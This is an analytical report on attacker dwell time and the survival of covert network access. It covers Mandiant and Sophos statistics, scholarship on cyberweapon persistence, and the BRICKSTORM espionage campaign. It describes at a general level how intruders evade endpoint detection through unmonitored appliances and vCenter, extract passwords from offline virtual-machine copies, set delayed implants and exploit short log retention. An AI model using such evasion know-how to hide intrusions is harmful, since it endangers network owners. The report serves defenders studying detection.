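# Attacker dwell time and how long covert network access survives

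## What dwell time measures and how hidden access ends

Dwell time is the number of days from an intruder's first entry into a computer network to the discovery of the intrusion. Companies that investigate break-ins publish the figure every year, and it is the usual measure of how long intruders go unnoticed. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, reports a global median of 14 days for the cases it investigated in 2025 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

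A median describes the middle case, and a few cases last much longer. Some intruders who work for governments have kept access to foreign networks for years. Often they want to read documents, but sometimes the purpose is pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a network now in order to disrupt it later. Pre-positioning depends far more on lasting access than spying does, because a spy who loses access keeps the documents already collected, while a saboteur who loses it before the order comes has gained nothing. Whether an intruder can count on access planted today still working years from now is a question for power grids, telephone networks and now AI compute, meaning the clusters of specialised chips, with their networks, power and cooling, on which companies train and run AI models.

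### The course of an intrusion

Mandiant's yearly reports divide an attack into stages, and *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019), a paper on defending cloud software, uses those stages as its reference model. The intruder first does reconnaissance, finding out who works for the target and which of its machines face the internet, and then breaks in. In 2025 the most common way in was an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, which was used in 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. In another 11 per cent, the intruder tricked someone over the telephone.

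The most prized exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has issued a fix. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same investigations, Kutscher (2026) estimates that exploitation now begins on average seven days before the patch comes out. Even owners who install every update on the day it appears can therefore be attacked before they have the fix.

An intruder who gets into a network first has a foothold, one compromised device or account through which to return. A single foothold is easily lost, and it is rarely on the machine the intruder cares about. From there the intruder tries to obtain administrator rights, maps the network from inside and spreads to other machines. These steps leave traces, so the intruder has a reason to tamper with the records. Intruders who mean to stay also set up persistence, a way to get back in after a restart or a password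 change.

The intruder also has to run the operation, usually through a control server on the internet that sends commands to the implanted software and receives the stolen data. Recorded Future's *The 4th in the 5th*, an essay on time in hacking operations, treats each of these contacts as a moment of exposure, so an operation that collects documents every week runs the risk every week. On this account, somebody eventually notices. Discovery should lead to eviction, which means removing every foothold the intruder has in the network, but it is hard to remove them all. Even after a complete eviction, the cycle may start again, because the intruder is free to try another way in.

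Sabotage adds a long preparation stage. In *Cyber C2*, a study by Australian defence scientists, Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction between event-based operations, in which personnel in the field set off a tool for an immediate local effect, and presence-based operations, which start with a lengthy intrusion and end in an attack. Presence-based operations need many months to years for reconnaissance, building effects suited to the target and reaching the right systems. If part of that work has to happen inside the network, access that lasts six months may end before the attack is ready.

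### Dwell time, access lifetime and usable access

Dwell time is the time from an intruder's entry to the discovery of the intrusion. Access lifetime is the time from entry until the intruder's last way in closes, whether or not anyone noticed the intrusion. The two can differ a great deal, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on 1 January. In June the company scraps the only server the intruder controls, and in November an analyst finds traces of the break-in on an old backup. The dwell time is ten months and the access lifetime is five months. Suppose instead that the analyst detects the intruder in February and the company cleans every machine it knows about, but a forgotten router lets the intruder back in until the end of December. The dwell time is then one month and the access lifetime is a year. If the company scraps the server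 in June and nobody ever examines the backup, the intrusion has no dwell time and appears in no statistics.

Incident-response figures therefore leave out intruders who are still inside a network undetected and those who lost their access without ever being detected. Omitting the first group makes hidden access look shorter-lived than it is, while omitting the second probably makes it look longer-lived. Nobody knows how large either group is, so the 14-day median cannot be used as an estimate of how long access lasts.

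A saboteur needs a still narrower kind of access, usable access, which still reaches the system the intruder wants to affect. That system is often operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as power, cooling or pumps. Access to ordinary office computers may or may not lead to the OT. The political scientist Max Smeets gives an example in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. A ransomware gang got into the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, but never reached the operational side, so it could not have worked the valves. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it could no longer bill anyone and partly as a precaution.

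An intruder can also lose usable access while the foothold remains intact. For example, a plant may cut the link between its office network and its controllers, or replace the controllers, and the intruder may not know. Leuprecht, Szeman and Skillicorn (2019), in *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber*, compare a pre-positioned weapon to a sleeper agent, because it cannot report its status without endangering its concealment. The attacker therefore cannot be sure that the weapon still works until triggering it. An intruder who wants to be certain has to check, which can lead to detection.

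### What defenders watch and what they miss

Most large organisations rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on computers and flags suspicious behaviour. EDR works on laptops and ordinary servers, but it generally does not run on edge devices, the machines on a network's boundary such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways (which let staff connect from outside). These devices have little storage and no room for standard security tools. According to Kutscher, malware on them routinely survives reboots and the usual clean-up, and investigators find little to examine afterwards. Hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual computers on one physical machine, often lack EDR too.

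Careful intruders also avoid bringing much malware. Instead, they use stolen accounts and the network's own administrative tools, a practice called living off the land. When an intruder uses an administrator's password in one of these tools, the record looks like the administrator's own work, so to find the intruder, someone has to know what the real administrator was doing at the time.

Log retention is the length of time an organisation keeps its records of connections and logins, and ninety days is standard. If an intruder got in a year ago, the record of the entry was deleted nine months ago, and investigators can no longer tell which entry point to close or how many other footholds to look for. The entry date may then be an estimate, which makes the dwell time an estimate too.

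All of this lowers the chance that someone notices the intruder, but it does much less to prevent routine network operations from ending the intruder's access.

### How access ends

The victim's own staff found the first evidence in 52 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43 per cent the year before. In 34 per cent, the first warning came from outside. Such a warning can result from an investigation at a different victim. Antivirus and threat-intelligence companies hunt for state hacking campaigns and publish what they find. After that, any copy of the intruder's tools on any network can reveal an intrusion. An intruder who uses the same tools against fifty targets can therefore lose access to many of them within a week.

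In the remaining 14 per cent of cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the intruder. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand money for the data they have locked, and in ransomware cases the share was 44 per cent. Sabotage usually exposes the intruder too. As Smeets points out in the interview, an attacker who wipes thousands of computers can expect detection. Intruders can use hidden access in this way only once, but they choose when to do so.

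Discovery by any of these routes ends the secrecy. It ends the access only if the eviction works.

Access can also end without the defenders being aware of it. An update may close the flaw the intruder was using to get back in, but it does not by itself remove software the intruder has already installed, so a patched network may still have someone in it. Staff may change a password, or a technician may replace an old machine without copying the implant to the new one. Police or a hosting company may seize the control server, leaving the implant without instructions. In power systems, a restart may be enough. *Cyber-attack TTP analysis for EPES systems* (2023), which covers attacks on electrical power and energy systems, lists maintenance restarts, changed credentials and system updates as occasions on which intruders lose access.

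Recorded Future goes further and attributes most lost access to changing environments more than to security tools. A network migration, for example, can cut off an intruder nobody knew was there. The essay has no figures for this, and they would be hard to collect, since the defender never knew about the intruder and the intruder does not publish. The risk to the intruder grows with time, because few organisations go three or four years without replacing equipment. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* proposes that defenders cause this loss of access deliberately, by designing systems so that even an undetected attacker loses access to compromised machines as fast as possible.

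### Smeets on why cyberweapons do not keep

*A Matter of Time*, Smeets's 2018 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, makes the fullest case against counting on old access. Smeets argues that a cyberweapon can cause harm only temporarily, and that this makes it different from other weapons in kind as well as in degree. He divides the weapon into the vulnerability it exploits, the access it depends on and the payload, which is the code that does the damage. In six propositions, he holds that the type of each component, together with the character of the attacker and defender, explains why some weapons last longer than others.

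The vulnerability, the access and the payload can each fail separately. The vulnerability lasts until someone fixes it, and Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, note that a routine update can remove a flaw nobody knew was there. The access lasts until it ends in one of the ways described above. An attacker whose only foothold was on a firewall that has since been replaced can't use a flaw that still works. The payload becomes outdated when the target changes, since sabotage tools often fit only one make of equipment.

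Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sets out Smeets's timeline of a software vulnerability. It runs from the day a programmer writes the flaw, through its discovery, its first use, the maker's learning of it and public disclosure, to the release of a patch, though not always in that order. A conspicuous payload shortens the time between first use and the maker's awareness, because code that takes down a whole system draws attention faster than code that copies files. Having many targets also shortens it, because any one of them may raise the alarm. A quiet intruder with a single target therefore has the best chance of staying hidden, and pre-positioning roughly fits that description until the day of the attack.

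Hall reports two studies that give a rough idea of how long vulnerabilities stay secret. Ablon and Bogart examined 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and found that they lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered, though about a quarter did not last eighteen months. Bilge and Dumitras looked at zero-days that attackers were already using and found that the attacks went on for an average of 312 days before they were discovered, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but a flaw that an attacker has not yet used seems to last much longer than one in use. Planted access counts as in use because the intruder has already put something on someone else's machine.

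Salmond and colleagues dispute that covert access is generally short-lived, arguing that some access, such as access to operational technology (OT), lasts much longer than the rest. Owners patch OT less often than other systems. It may connect to other networks only occasionally, run unusual software or sit where technicians cannot easily reach it. Owners who find an intruder there may also have trouble removing them. This is a real exception, and it matters because OT is what a saboteur most wants to reach.

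Some systems also stay unpatched for years. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed the Heartbleed flaw in April 2014, but Hall and Rowe cite a January 2017 search that still found 199,594 vulnerable devices. That is plenty of targets for a criminal who will take any victim, but it helps a saboteur who wants to attack one particular plant only if that plant's devices are among them.

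Baiardi and Sammartino argue in *Cyber Warfare* that people who call cyberweapons short-lived focus too much on the payload and overlook the infrastructure behind it, which an attacker can use to send a weapon new parts when a patch disables the old ones. Defenders need days or weeks to produce and apply a patch, and a new version of the weapon can be ready sooner. This seems right for an operation with people working on it, but it does not apply to access that someone plants and then leaves alone, because every new part has to travel over a connection that still works and that a defender might notice. Smeets himself writes in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (2018) that keeping such capabilities effective takes constant effort.

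An intruder who wants access to last for years thus has to choose between maintaining it and leaving it alone. Hall and Rowe summarise Axelrod and Iliev's mathematical model of when to use a cyberweapon, which has a separate term for the risk in each choice. Stealth is the chance that a weapon remains usable after its owner has used it, and persistence is the degree to which it remains usable if the owner waits. The survival of access depends only on persistence if the intruder leaves it alone, but also on stealth if the intruder returns to check or repair it.

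## The incident-response record from 2011 to 2025

Mandiant's median dwell time was 416 days in 2011 and 14 days in 2025. Each figure covers the intrusions that Mandiant's consultants investigated in that period. According to SecurityWeek's *The Battle Continues* (2024), one company's cases don't give a complete picture of intrusions worldwide, but they do allow a comparison of general trends. Even the trends require some caution, because Mandiant's clients and their attackers change from year to year.

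The table gives the series from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*. The figures up to 2023 match those in the *M-Trends 2024 Special Report*, and the 2024 figures match those in the *M-Trends 2025 Report*. Medians by source of discovery start in 2015. From 2018 on, Mandiant also sorts its cases into bands by dwell time, and the last two columns add those bands together.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Median when the victim's own staff made the discovery | Median when the news came from outside | Share of cases in which own staff made the discovery | Share over six months | Share over one year |
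|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% | – | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% | – | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% | – | – |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% | – | – |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% | – | – |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% | 30.1% | 20.8% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
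| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

Some of these annual figures do not cover calendar years. The 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*, 2021), and the 2021 figure covers the fifteen months from October 2020 to December 2021 (Google Cloud, 2022). Changes of a day or two probably mean little. Mandiant described the one-day rise in 2024 as the first since its reports began, but the series also rose in 2017, from 99 days to 101.

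Long intrusions have become a smaller share of cases. In 2018 nearly a third of cases had lasted more than six months, and almost a fifth more than a year. By 2025 those shares had fallen to 11.6 and 6 per cent.

The published percentages give a rough estimate of 415 Mandiant investigations in 2025. All the shares reported for ransomware cases fit a total of 54 cases, and ransomware made up 13 per cent of investigations. On that estimate, about 25 of the intrusions had lasted more than a year, and the 0.2 per cent that had lasted five years or more is probably one case.

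### Who discovers the intrusion

In 2015, the median dwell time was 56 days when the victim's own staff discovered the intrusion and 320 days when someone outside the organization told them about it. The gap has narrowed a great deal since then, partly because of how Mandiant counts.

Until 2024, the "outside" figure combined warnings from the police or a security company with ransom notes from the intruders. Mandiant reports the two separately for 2024. Victims learned of an intrusion after a median of 5 days when the intruders told them, 26 days when another outside party did, and 10 days when their own staff found it. The combined outside median of 11 days is not typical of either outside group.

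This matters for 2025, when the outside figure appears to jump from 11 days to 25. Mandiant treats this as a significant increase, but most of it is probably a change of definition. Half of the intruders who announced themselves in 2025 did so within seven days, so a median that included them would almost certainly have been lower than 25. If the 2025 figure leaves out ransom notes, the right comparison is with the 26 days of 2024, and outsiders were no slower than before. (Both 25 and 26 appear in the 2026 report as the 2025 value.)

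When a victim learns of an intrusion from a ransom note, the dwell time measures how long the criminals needed to copy the data and lock the machines, not how long the victim took to detect them. Ransomware victims who found out another way often took longer. In 2024 the ransom note typically arrived after five days, but the median was 29 days in ransomware cases that the victim's own staff discovered. In 2025 the figures were five and 12 days.

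### Why the median fell

Mandiant attributes the long decline in dwell time to organisations and their outside helpers getting better at finding intruders, and to a growing share of ransomware cases, in which attackers act quickly and reveal themselves with a ransom demand.

Between 2011 and 2012 the share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 6 to 37 per cent, and the median dwell time fell from 416 days to 243. Since 2015 that share has shown no clear trend. It was 47 per cent in 2015 and 52 per cent in 2025, with a high of 62 per cent in 2017, when the median was still 101 days. The improvement since 2015 must therefore come mostly from faster discovery. Staff who discovered an intrusion took 56 days in 2015 and nine in 2025, and outside warnings also came much sooner. Mandiant suggests that warnings came faster in 2023 because of better communication between victims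 and the parties who notify them, and because of more ransom notes.

Ransomware's effect on dwell time was clearest in 2020, when the median fell from 56 days to 24. Steven Stone, a senior director at Mandiant, noted in Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021) that dwell time had halved in a year. Mandiant said the many ransomware investigations had "undoubtedly" lowered the figure, according to Vumetric's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021). In the Americas, where more than 27 per cent of cases involved ransomware, the median dropped from 60 days to 17. The ransomware cases there had a median of three days and made up 41 per cent of all cases that lasted two weeks or less.

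Ransomware explains less of the fall in median dwell time in later years. Mandiant's median was 16 days for all cases and 17 days for cases without ransomware in 2022, and 10 and 13 days in 2023. These gaps are small, so dwell time in cases without ransomware must also have fallen a lot over the decade.

The intruders in cases without ransomware include spies, but also gangs that steal data and threaten to publish it, thieves who go after cryptocurrency, and people who break in and sell their access to someone else. These criminals have little reason to stay for years. The yearly series has no separate line for espionage, so it cannot show how much faster defenders now find spies.

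The median dwell time for ransomware fell from nine days to five in 2023, and Mandiant's Nick Richard told TechTarget (*Mandiant*, 2024) that criminals may have been hurrying because they ran a greater risk of discovery. If so, better detection helped shorten dwell times even where defenders failed to stop the attack. SecurityWeek is more pessimistic about the same numbers, because successful ransomware attacks lower the median. In *M-Trends 2024*, Kutscher (2024) calls the ten-day median a big win but adds that Mandiant's red teams, which clients hire to test their defenses by attacking them, need only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives.

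A short dwell time therefore does not necessarily mean the attack failed. An intruder who needs a week to steal a database may not care about being discovered on the tenth day, but a saboteur still waiting for the order to act would.

### The rise in 2025

Mandiant attributes the increase from 11 days to 14 largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers. These workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities, and their wages go to the North Korean government. Their employers give them accounts, often with a good deal of access, so they don't have to break in. Espionage cases and IT-worker cases each had a median dwell time of 122 days, and several of the workers stayed undetected for more than a year.

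In 2025, espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant encountered, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Because one group can be responsible for a single intrusion or many, these percentages give only a rough indication of how the mix of cases changed.

The distribution of dwell times supports Mandiant's explanation and shows that the change was limited. Cases lasting one to six months, a range that includes 122 days, grew from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent of the total, while cases lasting more than six months fell from 13.4 to 11.6 per cent. The rise in the median is therefore not evidence that multi-year access is becoming more common.

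A fall in ransomware from 21 to 13 per cent of Mandiant's cases also contributed. On its own, this would have lowered the share of intrusions discovered within a week from 45.1 per cent to about 44. The actual share fell to 41.5 per cent, so the decline in ransomware explains a little under a third of the drop. The whole drop is small, at less than four percentage points, but it is enough to move the median by days because so many cases have dwell times close to it.

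The median espionage case went undetected for 122 days, nearly nine times the overall median of 14 days and between the medians for all cases in 2015 and 2016. The espionage median is therefore a better starting point for judging how long a state's intruders stay hidden. Mandiant gives an average of 393 days for espionage cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor.

### Sophos's clients and a study of 60 campaigns

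The security company Sophos reports a far lower figure for almost the same period. Its *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. If both companies measured the same thing, Sophos's clients would be finding intruders almost five times as fast as Mandiant's.

The clients are very different, though. In Sophos's sample, 84 per cent of organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half have 250 or fewer. Manufacturers are the largest group, at about a fifth. Such companies mostly attract criminals, who attack whatever they can get into. Sophos thinks intruders now move about as fast as they can once inside, and it also credits defenders with faster detection.

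Sophos also draws its cases from two services. Its managed detection and response service monitors customers' networks continuously, while its emergency team is called in after something has gone wrong. Monitored customers supplied 69 per cent of the cases and had a median dwell time of two days. The median for emergency cases was five days, or six excluding ransomware. The overall median of three days therefore depends on the proportion of each type in the sample.

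SecurityBrief UK reports that an earlier fall in Sophos's median dwell time, from four days to two, came from adding monitored customers to the analysis. The median could fall this way even if no company found its intruders faster.

Dwell time in the emergency cases may even have been rising at the time. Sophos says the latest median for these cases, five days, is 29 per cent lower than the year before, which implies a median of about seven days then. If the old figure of four days came from emergency cases alone, as SecurityBrief UK's explanation suggests, their median rose from four days to about seven in the same report where the headline figure fell from four to two.

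Neither company's overall median is much of a guide to how long state intruders stay. *Racing the Patch*, an article in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, examines 60 verified campaigns from January 2024 to July 2025 by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient groups that usually work for a government. Dwell time was longest, at 156 days, for intruders who lived off the land and shortest, at 42 days, for those who used zero-days.

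The 156-day figure for living off the land is plausible, since the method is hard to detect and the figure is not far from Mandiant's 122 days for espionage.

The 42-day figure for zero-days is much less reliable, because only five of the 60 campaigns (8.3 per cent) began with one. If the 42 days is an average, replacing a typical campaign among the five with one that lasted a year would raise it to about 107 days. Bilge and Dumitras found a far higher average, 312 days, for an older set of zero-day attacks.

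Researchers can label a campaign as a zero-day campaign only after someone has identified the flaw. If nobody ever finds the flaw, the campaign either goes unnoticed or is recorded with another explanation, or none, for how it began. The sample therefore favours zero-days that came to light quickly. The two categories can also overlap, because an intruder may enter through a zero-day and then live off the land. The study's advice that defenders should put identity controls and fast patching ahead of hunting for zero-days may well be right, but five campaigns are not enough to show that zero-days are a poor way to obtain lasting access.

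### Undiscovered intrusions, recent ones and missing logs

These statistics include only discovered intrusions, so the trend can be misleading. If the best espionage groups learn to hide so well that nobody finds them, their long intrusions drop out of the sample and the published median falls. The median can also rise because defenders did well, for example when researchers learn to recognise a particular implant and its victims find intruders who have been inside for two years.

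The growth of cybercrime distorts the figures in another way, by making dwell times look shorter. An intrusion that began last month cannot yet have a dwell time of three years, however well the intruder is hidden. When the number of break-ins is growing, recent cases make up a larger share of each year's discoveries than they would if the number were constant.

Suppose that defenders discover half of all intrusions at once and the other half after exactly three years. If the number of break-ins is constant, half of the cases discovered in any year are three years old. If break-ins grow by 50 per cent a year, this year has about 3.4 times as many as three years ago, and only 23 per cent of this year's discoveries are three years old, even though defenders are no better at finding intruders. The same problem affects any new technique, since an implant that first appeared eighteen months ago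 cannot yet have a known case longer than eighteen months.

Missing logs shorten the measured times further. Mandiant counts dwell time from the first evidence of malicious activity, and for an old intrusion the earliest evidence may no longer exist. Mandiant could not determine how the intruder got in for 34 per cent of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, which it says may indicate gaps in logging and detection. Among Sophos's cases, log-retention problems doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls that keep records for only seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

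When older logs are lost, an intruder who has been in a network for two years can appear in the statistics as a three-month case. This error mainly makes dwell times look shorter than they were. Sophos also excluded cases that its investigators could not clarify sufficiently. That is reasonable for such a report, but it is most likely to remove the cases with the poorest records, which probably include some of the longest intrusions.

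### A falling median with unchanged espionage

Changes in the mix of cases can lower the median a great deal even without these other effects. In an invented example, an incident-response company investigates 60 espionage cases in one year and 60 in a later year. In both years, these cases last 30, 90, 150 or 400 days, in equal numbers. The company also investigates criminal cases, which last 2, 5, 10 or 40 days, again in equal numbers. Only the number of criminal cases changes, from 40 to 240.

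| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage cases | 60 | 60 |
| Criminal cases | 40 | 240 |
| Median, espionage cases | 120 days | 120 days |
| Median, criminal cases | 7.5 days | 7.5 days |
| Median, all cases | 40 days | 10 days |
| Cases lasting over a year | 15 | 15 |
| Share lasting over a year | 15% | 5% |

The overall median falls by three quarters, although spies and criminals are discovered no sooner. The share of cases lasting more than a year is also misleading, because it falls by two thirds. Only the number of those cases stays the same. If the company then lost most of its criminal cases, its median would climb back to 40 days, and commentators would suspect that intruders had become stealthier.

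Mandiant's real series has the same general shape, with median dwell time falling from 78 days in 2018 to 14 in 2025 and the share of cases over a year falling from 19 per cent to 6. Better detection very likely explains some of this, since it would be odd if EDR had made no difference. But how much it explains can't be determined from the figures by source of discovery, because they also depend on the mix of cases. A company's own staff will record shorter dwell times if more of the intruders they face are criminals who are easy to notice.

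A series of median dwell times for espionage cases alone, going back to 2011, would be a much better test of whether spies are being caught sooner. It would still leave out spies who were never found, but a wave of ransomware cases could not lower it. The 2025 espionage median of 122 days is only one point in such a series, so it cannot show a trend.

Many of the intruders in Mandiant's sample were never trying to keep their access, so the 6 per cent of cases that lasted more than a year is not the probability that a state intruder's access will survive that long.

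## BRICKSTORM and the 393-day average

In March 2025 Mandiant began responding to a series of break-ins at American organisations by intruders who clearly meant to keep their access. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that they went undetected for an average of 393 days. BRICKSTORM is the intruders' main backdoor, a program that lets someone outside a network control a machine inside it.

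Google and Mandiant attribute the break-ins to UNC5221 and closely related groups, which they suspect are linked to China. Mandiant gives "UNC" numbers to clusters of activity that it has not yet fully classified. In 2026, however, Kutscher assigned the BRICKSTORM campaign to UNC6201, which overlaps with UNC5221, so the average may describe the work of more than one group.

The victims included law firms, online software companies, business-process outsourcing firms and technology companies. At the law firms, the intruders mostly wanted information on American national security and international trade. They often targeted the email of particular people, including developers and system administrators. They used the software companies to reach those companies' customers. Kutscher describes a case in which a suspected UNC5221 cluster broke into a software provider and from there into an American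 government body and a legal organisation.

Yoder and colleagues think the intruders stole intellectual property from technology companies partly to find new zero-days, which they could use to break into other networks.

### What the average leaves out

Yoder and colleagues do not report how many cases the 393-day average covers or how widely those cases varied. Kutscher later reported that Mandiant came across BRICKSTORM in 1.2 per cent of its 2025 investigations. That is about five of roughly 415, which gives a rough guess at the number of cases behind the average.

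The 393-day average covers five cases. It describes the typical case well if all five lasted about a year, but four intrusions of 150 days and one of 1,365 would give the same average. Kutscher says that some intrusions in this campaign lasted several years. If one of the five lasted two years, the other four averaged about 309 days. The median was therefore probably below 393 days, and comparing the average with Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage exaggerates how unusual these intruders were.

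Lost evidence and undiscovered victims have the opposite effect on the 393-day average, as they do on Mandiant's yearly medians. The average also doesn't measure how long intruders kept their access, because in several cases they had already deleted BRICKSTORM from the machines and investigators found it only in old backups.

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), issued by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, gives dates for one victim. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a web server that stood between the internet and the victim's internal network. By the next day they were on an internal domain controller, a server that checks logins. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, so it lasted at least 510 days. It may have begun earlier, because someone had already planted a backdoor on the web server and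 the investigators could not tell how or when.

### Machines that nobody was watching

BRICKSTORM's operators preferred appliances, which are devices sold ready-made for one job, such as a firewall or a file store. EDR usually can't run on them. Yoder and colleagues note that many organisations have no complete list of their appliances, that security teams often don't monitor them, and that their logs often don't reach the central log store. An analyst who searches the central logs may therefore find no records from the machines the intruder is using.

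The intruders often moved from an appliance to the victim's VMware virtualisation servers, which may host most of the company's servers as virtual machines. One management program, vCenter, controls them all. The intruders logged in to vCenter with valid passwords, which they had probably captured on the appliance.

Control of vCenter let the attackers get around EDR even where the organisation had installed it. In at least two cases, they copied entire virtual servers that held the organisation's passwords and took the passwords from the copies. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside never ran. With the passwords, they could pass for administrators elsewhere in the network.

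They also left few traces of the installation. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruders create an account, use it to install BRICKSTORM and then delete the account, all in less than thirteen minutes.

Appliances also give an intruder some protection from routine maintenance. According to Kutscher, network devices often run for long periods without a restart, get patches late and are sometimes missing from the patching programme. CISA found that BRICKSTORM also checks whether it is running properly and, if not, reinstalls and restarts itself.

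The intruders also kept backup access. They typically did their daily work through one copy of BRICKSTORM and held two or more other compromised appliances in reserve. As a hypothetical example, if each of three footholds had a 30 per cent chance of being lost to ordinary maintenance in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing all three that year would be 2.7 per cent. Reserves are much less useful against discovery, because an investigator who finds one infected appliance will check the others.

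Finding the intruders at one victim also did less than usual to expose them at others. Among the copies of the backdoor that Mandiant recovered, the intruders did not reuse a malware file, and no two victims shared a control domain, the internet name through which the backdoor received commands. A security company that caught them at a law firm therefore could not simply send everyone else a list of addresses to block. Some of the control traffic also went through commercial cloud services, where it looked like normal business.

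### Ninety days of records for a year-long stay

When an intruder has been present for 393 days, the usual 90 days of logs don't cover the first 303. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, but Kutscher points out that even this is shorter than the average BRICKSTORM case, so the first 33 days would still be missing.

Investigators most need the logs from those days. In the case CISA described, the attackers compromised an internal domain controller within a day of the first known activity, and an organisation that kept logs for 360 days would have no record of it by September 2025. EDR products often keep their alerts for 180 days or more, but they typically keep the detailed record of what happened on each computer for only 7 to 30 days.

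Some evidence survives in Windows servers' records of user access, which often go back much further than ordinary logs, and in old backups, which may contain the malware. Investigators probably use these sources to date year-old intrusions, but they can rarely use them to determine how the intruders got in. Mandiant established that the intruders had used a zero-day in at least one case. In others, it found that they had worked from edge devices early on but could not prove how they had taken those devices over. The intruders also had tools for erasing the evidence.

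Kutscher accepts that missing such evidence severely reduces a victim's confidence in the clean-up. Longer log retention helps only if it covers the intruder's whole stay. In an average case, logs kept for 180 days instead of 90 would still not have covered the initial entry.

### An implant set to wait for months

At one organisation, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal vCenter server after the victim had begun investigating. They set it to wait until a date several months away before trying to contact its control domain. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the intruders were monitoring the victim and could adapt quickly.

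An implant like this one can remain on a network that shows no suspicious traffic for six weeks after investigators have removed every foothold they know about. Companies judge an eviction partly by what happens afterwards, so they may take the quiet as a sign that the job is finished. To remove the implant, someone has to find the file itself or rebuild the server from a copy known to be clean, and a recent backup may contain the implant too.

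The timing of the installation also matters. A list of infected machines that investigators draw up in the first week can be out of date by the third, because the intruders are still infecting more. Investigators therefore have a better chance of evicting them by closing every known foothold at once, before the intruders can react, but finding all the footholds takes time, and the intruders remain inside while the search continues.

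The delay also creates risks for the intruder. When the date comes, the server must still be in service and the intruder must still control the domain. Until then, the implant sends no sign that it has survived, a problem Leuprecht, Szeman and Skillicorn describe for any pre-positioned weapon. Mandiant found this copy, so the attempt presumably failed. It is also the only copy with a timer that Mandiant reported, and the timer was set for months. The case gives little reason to think an implant could be left alone for five years, but a victim should take it seriously when deciding how long to keep looking.

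### How investigators found the backdoor

Lists of known addresses and files were nearly useless against this campaign, so investigators searched for patterns in the code. The intruders changed BRICKSTORM from victim to victim, but its core stayed recognisable. Google published the patterns with its September 2025 report, along with a free scanning program that runs on appliances. Some backup systems can run the same search over everything they store, and several Mandiant customers found BRICKSTORM that way.

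Defenders can also detect the intruders by watching how the appliances behave. The management side of a firewall or storage device has little reason to contact the internet except to fetch updates and send crash reports to its maker. If it holds a lasting connection to anywhere else, or logs in to an employee's computer, something is probably wrong. Suspicious connections are harder to spot on ordinary computers because staff visit new sites all day.

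Owners can therefore reduce this blind spot. They cannot install EDR on most appliances, but they can list them, restrict what the appliances may connect to and send their logs to a central store. The intruders lasted as long as they did because few owners had done so. Intruders would find it harder to stay for 393 days in an organisation that did all three, though they could still get in through a supplier. In the case CISA described, the intruders reached vCenter with the account of an outside company that managed systems for the victim.

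Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports Google's warning that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years.

### New tools and new cases since September 2025

Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026), in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, found that the intruders had replaced copies of BRICKSTORM with a new backdoor, GRIMBOLT, in September 2025, the same month that Google published its findings. GRIMBOLT is harder to analyse. Ukhanov and colleagues can't say whether the change was a planned upgrade or a reaction to the investigations. The timing suggests a reaction, but GRIMBOLT used the same control server as the BRICKSTORM copy it replaced, which would be an odd choice if the intruders feared that investigators had found the old backdoor.

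These copies were on a Dell product that duplicates virtual machines so that a company can recover from a disaster. The intruders got in through a built-in administrator password, a flaw that Dell had not yet fixed. They had been using it since at least mid-2024, about twenty months before Google disclosed it in February 2026. That is roughly twice the 312-day average that Bilge and Dumitras found for zero-day attacks. The flaw may have gone unnoticed for so long partly because there were few targets. VPN Central's *Dell RecoverPoint VMs Zero-Day CVE-2026-22769 Exploited Since Mid-2024* reports fewer than a dozen confirmed victim organisations, all in North America.

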